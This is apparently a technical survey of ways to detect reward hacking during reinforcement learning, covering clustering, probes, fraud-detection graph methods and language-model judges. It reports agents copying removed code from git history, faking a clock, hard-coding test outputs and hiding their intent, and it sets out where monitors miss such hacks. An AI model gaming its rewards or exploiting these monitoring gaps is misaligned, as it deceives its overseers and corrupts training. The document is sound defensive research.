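Zhong and colleagues tested it on more than 63,000 actions from evaluations of finished models. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its creators have removed from a project, a cluster of git commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was copying the original code, which was still in the project's history. Nobody had reported this flaw. After the maintainers fixed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each, which is probably two tasks, since every score is a multiple of one sixteenth.

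The other two tests involved known exploits. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating, with its actions on the ordinary versions of the tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, they compared the model iQuest with four other models. They measured effort as the number of actions a reviewer would read before reaching one that was itself clearly an exploit, averaged over ten repetitions.

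| Order in which the reviewer reads | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Densest regions of the suspect group, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions outside the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| As spread out as possible | 11 | 149 | 40 |

The bottom row shows masking in practice. Spreading the reading as widely as possible favours isolated actions, but the exploits had formed dense clusters within their own group, so this approach was slower than reading at random. The third row uses HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, to score each action by how badly it fitted the other groups' clusters. Even with settings chosen in hindsight to suit each test, it mixed one-off oddities with repeated exploits. Density alone did about as well on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing groups mattered less than the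 method's description suggests. The comparison did make a large difference on ImpossibleBench, where exploits made up 1.1% of actions.

None of this took place during training. A natural way to adapt it is to have the trusted and current checkpoints attempt the same tasks, and to use their rollouts as the two groups. An exploit that has spread would then be common in the current group and rare in the trusted one, even if it appeared in 90% of current rollouts. A very new exploit would be harder to find because a few rollouts may not form a visible cluster. Pooling batches helps because, at a hacking rate of 1%, 20 batches of the running example contain about 51 hacks. Using cheaper models for the summaries and the map hardly changed the results, which would help limit costs when a batch can hold thousands of tool calls.

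The researchers give no false-positive rate, since the method is only used to choose what to read. Many distinctive clusters will be legitimate changes in strategy. The method also compares single actions, so it could miss an exploit made up of individually ordinary steps.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also sorts responses without labels. It uses a compact record of each response's gradients, which are the directions in which the response would change the model's weights. K-means divides these records into two groups, an expert reads samples to decide which group is hacking, and each response gets a score for how strongly it belongs to that group. The expert doesn't need to know the loophole beforehand. But k-means returns two groups whether or not any hacking has occurred. When only 2% of rollouts are hacks, it may well divide the batch by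 some larger difference, such as the type of task, so the method seems better suited to runs where hacking is already common.

### Keeping an early detector accurate

A small number of labels from an early checkpoint can make a detector much more precise. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to place agents' transcripts on a map according to their rewards and other recorded data, then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum that separates known hacks from honest work. The probe caught 83.0% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 71.3% for a language-model judge given the same information, and cost roughly one ten-thousandth as much per transcript. If 2% of rollouts contained hacking, its precision would be about 25%. The labelled hacks came from known exploits, so these results may not hold for new kinds.

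A developer can use a trusted model's rollouts to set the alarm threshold, even if that model can't supply examples of hacks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained to hack, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2% of honest passes from the models before that training. Its two benchmarks had 187 and 596 such passes. On the smaller set, three or four episodes determined the threshold, so the real false-positive rate could easily have been 1% or 4%. A developer can collect thousands of rollouts from an early checkpoint and set the false-positive rate more precisely.

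Probes that read the policy's own activations can also become less accurate during training, because training changes those activations. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, compared a probe frozen before training with one refitted afterwards. Over 14 runs, the refitted probe was right 97.5 to 98.8% of the time. The frozen probe was right 87 to 95% of the time in the six runs where a fair share of honest behaviour survived, but only 51 to 73% in the eight where honesty had almost disappeared, which are the runs where a developer would most need it.

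However, the frozen probe still ranked most pairs of cases correctly, and its AUC never fell below 0.916. The main fault was that the old threshold no longer suited the new scores. A developer could run a fixed set of checked examples through every checkpoint and use their scores to reset the threshold, without labelling anything new.

A model's internal representations can also drift when its outputs look normal. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a run in which the researchers penalised rollouts that a probe flagged, and hacking never took hold. The representations still drifted throughout the run, and by step 400 they had moved about half as far as in hacking runs with the same kind of drift. The researchers tested the probe on outputs from earlier hacking models and concluded that it would probably misclassify hacks that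 appeared later. They recommend tracking drift whatever the outputs look like.

Another option is to keep the whole detector fixed. The training software can run each new transcript through a frozen copy of the early model and apply the probe to that copy's activations, which later updates cannot change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) offers some indirect support from experiments that used penalties during training. Its policies were trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, and then tested on chess puzzles with the solution in a forbidden file. Policies whose penalty came from a frozen base model solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, while those whose penalty came from their own activations solved 48 to 60% honestly. Both kinds opened the file at most 0.4% of the time. The frozen copy requires an extra pass over every transcript, and it may represent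 a late exploit poorly if the early model could not interpret it.

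## Linking rollouts that share an exploit

An isolation forest gives a hack a lower anomaly score the more often it recurs. *Link analysis* uses the repetition as evidence instead. Fraud investigators draw a graph that joins accounts to the things they share, such as a phone, a delivery address or the hour when they are active. A new account that buys a gift card looks harmless alone, but thirty such accounts that all use the same two phones are suspicious as a group.

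An exploit in a training run should leave similar links between rollouts, but no published study appears to have tested a graph-based fraud method on a training run. The closest existing methods are the one in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, which clusters rollouts by their gradients, and TRACE, by Wang and colleagues, which clusters them by how early they earn their reward. Neither links rollouts through shared code or text.

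### Searching for a dense group

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searches for fake reviews and purchased followers. It uses a graph with users on one side and products or followed accounts on the other. An edge joins a user to each product they reviewed or account they followed. People who sell followers use the same fake accounts for many customers, which creates an unusually dense block of edges.

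For any set $S$ of users and objects, the density score is

$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{(i,j)\in S}c_{ij}\Bigr),$$

where $a_i$ is any prior suspicion about node $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of an edge. With no prior suspicion and equal weights of 1, the score is simply the number of edges per node. Two users who both reviewed the same two products score 1, although every possible edge is present. A block of 50 users and 50 products with 70% of the possible edges scores 17.5.

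There are far too many subsets to check, so FRAUDAR works by elimination:

1. Start with every node in the graph.
2. Remove the node that takes the least weight with it.
3. Update the totals of its neighbours and repeat until no nodes are left.
4. Return whichever of the sets along the way had the highest score.

The result always scores at least half as much as the best possible set. Each node in the best set contributes at least the set's score, since removing a node that contributed less would raise the average. Just before the search first removes one of these nodes, every node still in the graph contributes at least as much as that node, and therefore at least the best score. Adding up these contributions counts each edge at most twice, so the graph's score at that point is at least half the best score.

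Edges to popular objects should count for less, because millions of honest people follow the same celebrities. FRAUDAR gives each edge a weight of $1/\log(d+5)$, where $d$ is the number of users connected to the object. This weighting also protects against *camouflage*, in which fake accounts follow celebrities to look normal, because the extra edges lie outside the fraudulent block and don't change the weights inside it. If the weights depended on how many accounts each user follows, a fraudster could lower the weights inside the block by following more people.

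On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts with 68% of the possible links between them. Labellers checked a sample of accounts without knowing which ones FRAUDAR had selected. They found that 57% of the selected followers were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of random accounts.

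### Accounts that act in lockstep

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, add timing, to catch accounts that inflate the number of Likes on Facebook Pages. They look for at least $n$ users and $m$ Pages such that every user liked at least a share $\rho$ of the Pages at nearly the same time as the others. If user $i$ liked Page $j$ at time $t_{ij}$, the Like counts when

$$|t_{ij}-t_j|\le\Delta t,$$

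where $t_j$ is a central time for that Page. Each Page has its own central time, so a group that serves one customer in January and another in July still counts as one group.

The search starts from a random Like and collects users who liked that Page at about the same time. It then picks the $m$ Pages that most of these users liked close together, moves each Page's central time to the average time of their Likes, and collects matching users again. The group stops changing after a few rounds. Facebook runs many of these searches in parallel from different starting Likes.

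Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups and traced all of them to deceit. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions and only five from fake accounts. In synthetic data, one pass of the search often missed attacks of the minimum size but caught nearly all the attackers in larger ones.

### The rollout-fragment graph

In a training run, tasks can take the place of users, and *fragments* of rollouts can take the place of products or Pages. A fragment might be a few lines of code with standardised variable names, a sequence of three tool calls, or a phrase from the policy's reasoning. An edge joins a task to a fragment if a rollout on that task contains the fragment, and the training step is the edge's timestamp. Tasks make better nodes than rollouts because 16 attempts at one task share a lot of code even when none of them uses an exploit.

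Suppose the policy attempts 80 different tasks over five steps of the running example. In each of twelve tasks, on subjects from graph search to date arithmetic, one rollout contains the same fragment, a helper named `assertEqual` that never raises an error. Until now, the fragment had appeared in about 1% of tasks. If tasks were independent, the chance of finding it in twelve or more of 80 would be about 3 in 100 billion. Even if the developer tracks 100,000 such fragments, the chance of finding any of them in that many tasks would be about 3 in a million.

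All twelve rollouts also got full marks. At the ordinary pass rate of 36%, the chance of all twelve passing is about 1 in 210,000, but on easy tasks with a 90% pass rate it is 28%. The developer should therefore compare the scores with each task's own history. Someone reading passes at random would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because the twelve are scattered among about 460 passes.

A simple count is enough when an exploit leaves one fragment, but the density score becomes useful when it leaves several. Suppose the twelve rollouts share six fragments, and each of the 80 tasks also has five fragments that occur nowhere else. With natural logarithms, each edge to a shared fragment has a weight of 0.35, and each edge to a one-off fragment has a weight of 0.56.

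| Set of nodes | Density score |
|---|---|
| All 80 tasks and 406 fragments | 0.51 |
| One ordinary task and its five fragments | 0.47 |
| Twelve tasks and six shared fragments | 1.41 |
| Twelve tasks and only one shared fragment | 0.33 |
| 80 tasks and 20 pieces of boilerplate, each in 64 tasks | 3.02 |

FRAUDAR first removes the one-off fragments, because removing each one lowers the total edge weight by only 0.56. The 68 ordinary tasks then have no edges, so it removes them next. This leaves the twelve tasks and six shared fragments. Removing any of these lowers the score, so the search returns that block.

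The last two rows of the table show where the method fails. A single shared fragment scores less than one ordinary task because the divisor counts all twelve tasks. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) also found experimentally that FRAUDAR handles unbalanced blocks badly. Boilerplate, such as import lines and standard loops, scores more than twice as much as the exploit, even after the correction for popularity. Hooi and colleagues observe that a fraudulent block much less dense than the densest honest blocks will probably escape detection, and honest programs have far more in common with each other than honest shoppers do. The developer should therefore exclude fragments that were already common in rollouts from a trusted early checkpoint.

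The protection against camouflage also applies here, since surrounding an exploit with ordinary code does not lower the block's score. Rewording is a bigger problem, because the same trick written in twelve ways produces twelve fragments that don't match. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) handles loosely coordinated fraud by first building a graph of similar objects. A developer could do the same with fragments, or replace the code with one-line summaries of what it does.

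Some exploits leave no recurring trace. The log-reading agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* succeeded mainly on shortcuts with recognisable words, structures or templates. The researchers warn that detecting subtler hacks may require richer comparisons of meaning or a human auditor.

### When a sound technique spreads

Timing is weaker evidence in a training run than on Facebook. Facebook users mostly decide separately when to like a Page, but one policy generates every rollout, so anything it learns can quickly appear in many rollouts. If the twelve rollouts had instead shared a caching technique, which stores earlier results so that a slow solution finishes in time, the count, the density and the full marks could all have been the same.

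The developer therefore has to combine density with a check on true reward, for example by running stricter tests on the twelve solutions. If honest solutions fail the stricter tests 5% of the time, three or more of the twelve would fail by chance only 2% of the time. If the policy used the exploit because it couldn't find a real solution, most of the twelve should fail.

Someone still has to read the fragment even if all twelve solutions pass, because a correct solution can be accompanied by tampering. But one reading covers all twelve rollouts, which is probably the best reason to try link analysis when reviewers are scarce.

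### Finding the shop where thieves copied the cards

The developer can see what the policy is doing by reading the fragment, but also needs to know in which environment the policy learned to do it. Banks have a similar problem when thieves copy cards at one shop and spend the money elsewhere. *BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) searches for the shop using a graph that links each card to the places where its owner used it.

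Counting defrauded cards per shop mostly picks out large shops, which have many customers of every kind. The share of a shop's cards with fraud picks out tiny shops, where a few unlucky customers make a high percentage. BreachRadar instead alternates between two estimates:

$$b_{ij}=\frac{\theta_j}{\sum_{k\in L_i}\theta_k},\qquad \theta_j=\frac{\sum_i b_{ij}+\alpha}{|N_j|+\alpha+\beta}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the estimated probability that thieves compromised shop $j$, and $b_{ij}$ is that shop's share of the blame for fraud on card $i$, which is zero if the card had no fraud. $L_i$ is the set of shops where the owner used card $i$, and $N_j$ is the set of cards used at shop $j$. BreachRadar first splits the blame for each defrauded card evenly among its shops, then alternates between updating the probabilities and the blame until both converge.

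With the constants $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=15$, a small shop needs a higher share of defrauded cards to reach the same probability as a large one. A shop assigned all the blame for 200 defrauded cards out of 600 gets a probability of 0.33, while one assigned all the blame for 3 out of 6 gets only 0.15. When the researchers planted compromised shops in real payment data, BreachRadar achieved over 90% precision and recall with only a tenth of the exposed cards defrauded. After they doubled the number of defrauded cards by adding random ones, it still found about 75% of the shops at 50% precision.

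This method is difficult to use on a single training run. BreachRadar relies on cards having different histories to separate compromised shops from others, but a run has one policy that has visited every environment. A developer would need many policies trained on different mixtures of environments, and even ten comparable runs would provide very little data compared with the roughly 400,000 cards in each of BreachRadar's datasets.

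The developer can, however, measure how much each environment's grader rewarded the behaviour by comparing rollouts on the same task. The *uplift* is the average reward of rollouts with the fragment minus the average reward of those without it. A positive uplift means that the environment encourages the behaviour, although an honest technique would also have a positive uplift.

### The goblin case

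OpenAI used this comparison to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. A single mention of a goblin in an answer was harmless, and no training curve or evaluation showed the cause.

The first useful link was the system prompt for "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI then compared training outputs on the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher.

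The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI had also reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can reinforce a habit in later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a shared word needs checking before it is filtered out.

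OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the coding tool Codex to discourage the habit. The evidence for the cause is strong but indirect, since OpenAI does not report retraining a model without that reward.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller case of the same kind of spread. Agents received a reward of 0.02 for each message and learned to send duplicates. They also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. An investigator who looked only at the diary's reward would not have traced the duplicate entries to the message reward.

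### Ranking tasks by their influence

A task with few hacks can do more damage than one with many if its hacks teach the policy to cheat elsewhere. SimHack, the simulator behind the onset forecasts, estimates this influence. If $u_i$ is its list of numbers for the influence that hacks on task $i$ send, and $v_j$ is its list for the influence that task $j$ receives, then, apart from averaging and momentum, a hack on task $i$ with relative score $a$ changes the log-odds of hacking on task $j$ in proportion to

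$$a\,\langle v_j,u_i\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Deng and colleagues rank tasks by this additive effect. The top task is a grid-colouring problem, for which a sample rollout returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. The second is a problem for which the sample program returned its input. The third involves joining strings into a loop, and its sample program reversed the strings without solving the problem.

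Frequency would have been a poor guide to which behaviour would dominate. In the environment with visible example tests, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated. The sample rollouts make the ranking plausible, but removing the top tasks and retraining would test it better. Like the forecasts, the ranking can't cover an exploit that has only just appeared.

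### Tracing individual rollouts

Gradients show how each rollout changed the weights, so they might offer a more direct answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces undesirable outputs to training data using gradients of a model's internal representations, because methods that use all the weights scale badly. But Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several existing gradient methods on reinforcement learning and got discouraging results.

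Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few supervised examples taught it the association, and a bonus then reinforced the answer in some rollouts during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. The gradient methods identified the responsible rollouts more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. Among the steps that changed the model during the bonus period, every method performed at about chance.

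Scoring rollouts separately gave unstable results. For one checkpoint, generating a new set of responses lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Searching highly rewarded rollouts for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the responsible ones, but only because the planted behaviour was a fixed word.

Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal retrained without the rewarded rollouts, which lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of random rollouts did not change the rate. Each rate came from only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop is a difference of three responses.

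A developer could run the same test on a suspected environment by replaying part of the run with and without it. In the running example, each replay would go from step 148 to the earliest onset date at step 207, so one pair would take 118 steps. Onset varies between repeats of the same recipe, so one pair could mislead. Five pairs would take 590 steps, more than the whole original run, so it makes sense to narrow the list of suspects first by comparing rewards.

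## Reading transcripts with language models

Replaying part of a run can show which environment the model learned an exploit in, but the developer first has to know that the exploit exists. A jump in a curve, an outlying rollout or a shared fragment of code is only a reason to look for one. At a bank, an investigator reviews the flagged case and decides what happened. A training run produces too many cases for people to read, so developers give much of this work to language models.

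*FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding agent. Simple rules flag candidate transcripts, and a language model then judges each one, a role close to an investigator's. Its instructions warn that "Most candidates are false positives" and tell it to discard false positives instead of confirming the flag.

A language model can read transcripts in three ways. A single-rollout judge scores each transcript separately. A comparative judge reads several transcripts together and looks for unusual ones. A log-searching agent searches back and forth through the record of a whole run for behaviour that changed.

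### One transcript at a time

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled 10,919 agent transcripts to test language-model judges. They include 103 cases in which a model hacked without being prompted to, and 1,014 transcripts that people checked and found benign. The judge reads a transcript in chunks, each repeating the opening messages for context, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best judge caught 87% of the reward hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

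With this recall instead of the running example's 70%, CUSUM would take about 14 steps rather than 22 to detect hacking that occurs in 2% of independent rollouts.

The real recall is probably lower. METR found its hacks through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the set leaves out any hack that all three missed. During an evaluation of GPT-5, the judges also missed a few obvious hacks that METR found by other means. In one case, an agent had to speed up a program and instead altered the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this a 0 and described only legitimate optimisations.

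Thresholds are also hard to set. METR's judges rarely gave scores between the two extremes, and if most false alarms get the top score of 10, raising the threshold won't remove them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and colleagues ran a judge during training with a prompt that described the environment and reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. They set the judge's threshold using examples from the same environment because they found it difficult to calibrate accurately without them.

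### Honest failures that look like hacks

An honest failure can inflate the score, just as a hack does. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test around this problem. An agent checks customer orders against delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its list marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. It can also enter a wrong quantity in good faith and mark that order complete. An agent that makes mistakes on three of six orders and one that deletes three unfinished orders can both score 100% with only three orders completed correctly.

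A program labels each episode by replaying the actions, undoing the suspected manipulation and checking whether the score falls. The main set has 60 episodes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including 14 attempts to exploit the score and 35 honest failures. The judges in the table received the full log and a summary of how each action changed the list and the records.

| Judge | How the prompt defines manipulation | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
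|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raising the score without real progress | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Raising the score without real progress | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 |

With the rewritten prompt, the smaller model missed fewer exploits but raised more false alarms. Gemini was better at telling exploits from non-exploits, but because there were only 14 exploits, its recall under the second prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 84%. The fixed rules did best, as expected, because they test for nearly the same two actions that define the labels.

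The small judge did worse with more evidence. With the prompt that named two actions, it flagged 20 honest failures when given the summary of changes and 10 without it. In a second set with 275 honest episodes, the same judge and prompt flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes. In nearly all of those failures the score was too low, because the agent had done work without marking it complete, so inflated scores were not the main cause of the false alarms. Gemini had a low false-positive rate earlier, but in a later test without the summary it flagged 7 of 25 honest episodes in which the agent had entered two wrong results and marked everything complete.

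A transcript may also lack the evidence needed to tell whether a run was a hack. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a study of tools for recording how graders award scores, a model judged runs from the task, the transcript and the outcome, with no record of what the grader had read. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. Developers also have the grader's code and records, which show whether what an agent tried could have affected the reward. They can give these to the judge if tests on known cases show that the extra evidence helps.

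### An exploit missing from the instructions

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the prompts nor the rules mention. The agent adds orders that nobody asked for and completes them properly. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders can raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding and completing two extra ones.

Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. Yet 82 of its 100 explanations, across two prompts and two levels of evidence, mentioned the extra orders. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly reported the git search in the Hodoscope study without flagging it as manipulation.

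The 8-billion-parameter model, by contrast, flagged all 25 reward-hacking episodes and none of 25 honest ones when given the full log without the summary, but every explanation falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who looked for the removal would find nothing and might dismiss a correct alarm. Reviewers should therefore check whether the score was earned even when the judge's stated reason is false. Kezendirane suggests asking the judge to recompute the score without the suspicious action, but has not tested this.

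### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied the use of models' written reasoning to detect misbehavior. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a monitor given the reasoning of coding agents caught far more reward hacking than one given only their actions. Using such a monitor to set the reward can train the policy to hide its intent.

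METR found much less benefit from letting judges read the reasoning. Hiding it made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, although it made deliberate underperformance harder to detect. METR attributes the small difference to the evidence that reward hacks usually leave in the code. However, few of the hacked runs had visible reasoning, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect.

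*It's Just a Small Weapon* suggests that the strength of the judge matters. Its three judges, all Claude models set to a 2% false-positive rate, read transcripts from models trained to hack. On short programming problems, they caught most hacks whether or not they could see the models' reasoning. The exception was Haiku 4.5, the weakest judge, which missed more hacks without the reasoning when they came from models that had earlier learned to follow a written code of conduct. On larger bug-fixing tasks, all three judges caught fewer of those models' hacks than of the ordinary model's, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to recognise. The same judge's recall can therefore fall when hacking moves to different tasks.

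Reading the model's reasoning probably helps most when its actions are ambiguous. An empty `run_tests` is visible in the code, but a correct answer copied from a leaked file may look like the result of real work. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence of honesty, since AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it there.

### Comparing transcripts side by side

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether a judge does better when it can compare transcripts. Their benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning a policy could have earned its reward.

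The benchmark has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, of which 249 are benign. They average 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them to order, and three software engineers reviewed them, accepting about 81%. The hacks fall into 54 types in four areas:

- exploiting the tests, for example by deleting one or hard-coding its expected output;
- degrading the solution, for example by padding it with comments to raise a quality score;
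- exploiting outside information, for example by finding the answer on the web;
- manipulating the running system, for example by filling a cache with the expected results.

Six language models judged transcripts one at a time and in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 achieved the best result, 63% in groups, up from 45% on single transcripts. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but its stated measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hacked and benign classes. On the benchmark's overall mix of hacked and benign transcripts, a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33%. A judge with no false alarms would score 45% by catching about 12% of hacks and 63% by catching about 35%. These conversions are rough, because GPT-5.2 may have raised false alarms and the mix varied between groups, but they show that 63% is a modest result.

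Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparing transcripts, improving by 34 percentage points when it judged them in groups of ten. When it judged transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Moving to groups of five produced nearly all of the models' improvement in identifying the type of hack, and groups of ten added little more.

Judges also named the type of hack more accurately as the benign share of the group rose from 25% to 90%. They are therefore better suited to the early part of an outbreak, when most rollouts are honest. Once every attempt at a task uses the exploit, the judge has no honest attempts for comparison. A developer could add a few rollouts from a trusted checkpoint to each group, which is also the remedy for masking in an isolation forest, though nobody appears to have tested this with a judge.

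The 16 attempts at one task in the running example form a natural group. They should be easier to compare than the benchmark's transcripts, which all came from different tasks. But if each rollout has an independent 2% chance of containing a hack, 72% of these groups will contain none. The judge in the benchmark is prompted to identify "reward hacking outliers", which could produce false alarms in groups without hacks. Long agent transcripts may also not fit together in one prompt. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten transcripts because several models could take only 200,000 tokens.

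Wong and colleagues also use comparison, but without reading whole groups every time. A language model compares a sample of rollouts with control responses and lists the features that set them apart. It then merges duplicates and scores other rollouts against the list. They used this method to study which hacks their judge missed. Missed hacks tended to have more comments in the code, but the correlation between comments and the judge's accuracy was weak (−0.12).

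### What judges excuse and what they flag repeatedly

Judges in the TRACE benchmark classified mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, with F1 scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.95, compared with 0 to 0.4 for hacks that required understanding the task's purpose. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts per judge and found three common reasons for missed hacks: the user in the transcript had accepted the hack, the agent had been open about the shortcut, or the code looked merely badly engineered. Training environments often have no user to approve the work, but agents can still disclose their shortcuts, so the second reason would still be a problem.

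Running a judge several times and taking a vote removes some errors. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed on about 90% of transcripts, but on only 57% of those with runtime manipulation. Voting cannot remove false alarms that recur in every run, and the judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of benign transcripts. At that rate, a step without reward hacking in the running example would have about nine false alarms that voting could not remove.

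It is uncertain how well any of these figures carry over to training runs. The TRACE transcripts are synthetic, and Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on hacks produced by prompting often failed on hacks that arose during reinforcement learning.

### Searching a whole run

Some exploits look harmless in any single answer. One policy trained in CHERRL learned to end its health advice by telling the user to "feel free" to ask more, which a judge reading one answer would take for ordinary politeness. The exploit is visible only when someone compares early answers with late ones and sees how common the phrase has become.

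Giving a judge the whole log at once is not a good solution, even when the log fits in its context window. Martin and Roger, also cited by Kezendirane, found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. RHDA, the agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead chooses what to read. Its copy of the log includes the step, prompt, answer, overall score and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus for the planted feature.

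The agent has four groups of tools. The first reads steps and samples rollouts, and the second checks for signs of known shortcuts, such as words associated with high scores. The third runs Python code that the agent writes. The last records hypotheses and issues the final alert, which includes a step and the supporting evidence.

In one successful search, the agent sampled answers from the beginning, middle and end of the "feel free" run and noticed the closing phrase. It counted the phrase at widely spaced steps to find where its use was rising, then read that stretch closely. It placed the onset at step 91, which matches the reference step. If no hypothesis passes these checks, the agent can finish without raising an alert.

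The researchers compared two versions of the agent against Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and against judges that read isolated samples. The judges read three answers, with their reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one version of the judges also read the scores. The researchers tested all the detectors on the six CHERRL runs that developed hacking. In the table, the errors are averages over the runs in which a detector raised an alarm, and the costs are averages over four runs.

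| Detector | Error from reference onset | Distance outside reference interval | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 steps | 2 steps | 0 | $0.05 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 | not reported |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 45 | 14 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 46 | 37 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 70 | 55 | 0 | $0.46 |
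| Sampling judge | 72 | 57 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Sampling judge with scores | 100 | 85 | 3 | $0.003 |

Both sampling judges missed all three health runs. The researchers conclude that seeing the score can't replace an adaptive search across steps. But the agent had about 1.7 million tokens per run, compared with 0.1 million for the sampling judges, and a sampling judge with as many tokens might have found more.

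The fairest comparison is between the two detectors that use Qwen3.5-plus, because only their tools and procedure differ. RHDA's total error over six runs was 120 steps and Claude Code's was 198. The whole difference comes from the run with planted words in the instruction-following dataset, where RHDA was 16 steps off and Claude Code was 104 steps off. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer, with a total error of 94 steps against RHDA's 104, though RHDA still did better on distance outside the interval. RHDA's built-in checks for known kinds of shortcut may have helped it, because the planted features were of familiar kinds.

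RHDA is cheap mostly because it uses a cheap model, since Claude Code cost nearly as little with the same one. Repeated trials on four runs gave similar dates for most agents. The standard deviation was about 8 steps for RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus, 7 for Claude Code with Opus and 14 for Claude Code with Haiku. For the sampling judges it was 164 steps without scores and 119 with them, so a single date from either is very unreliable.

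A language model can correctly identify when reward hacking began but misidentify the exploit. In one self-praise run, RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B dated the start of the hacking to within one step but named a formatting template as the exploit, which would have led a developer to fix the wrong problem in the grader.

The agent can also fail by searching too little. In a development trial with another model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints and confidently reported an onset at step 631, when the reference onset was step 116. With a very small limit on tool calls, RHDA tended to report onsets near the end of the run, or no hacking in the format run. Raising the limit generally helped, but not every increase did.

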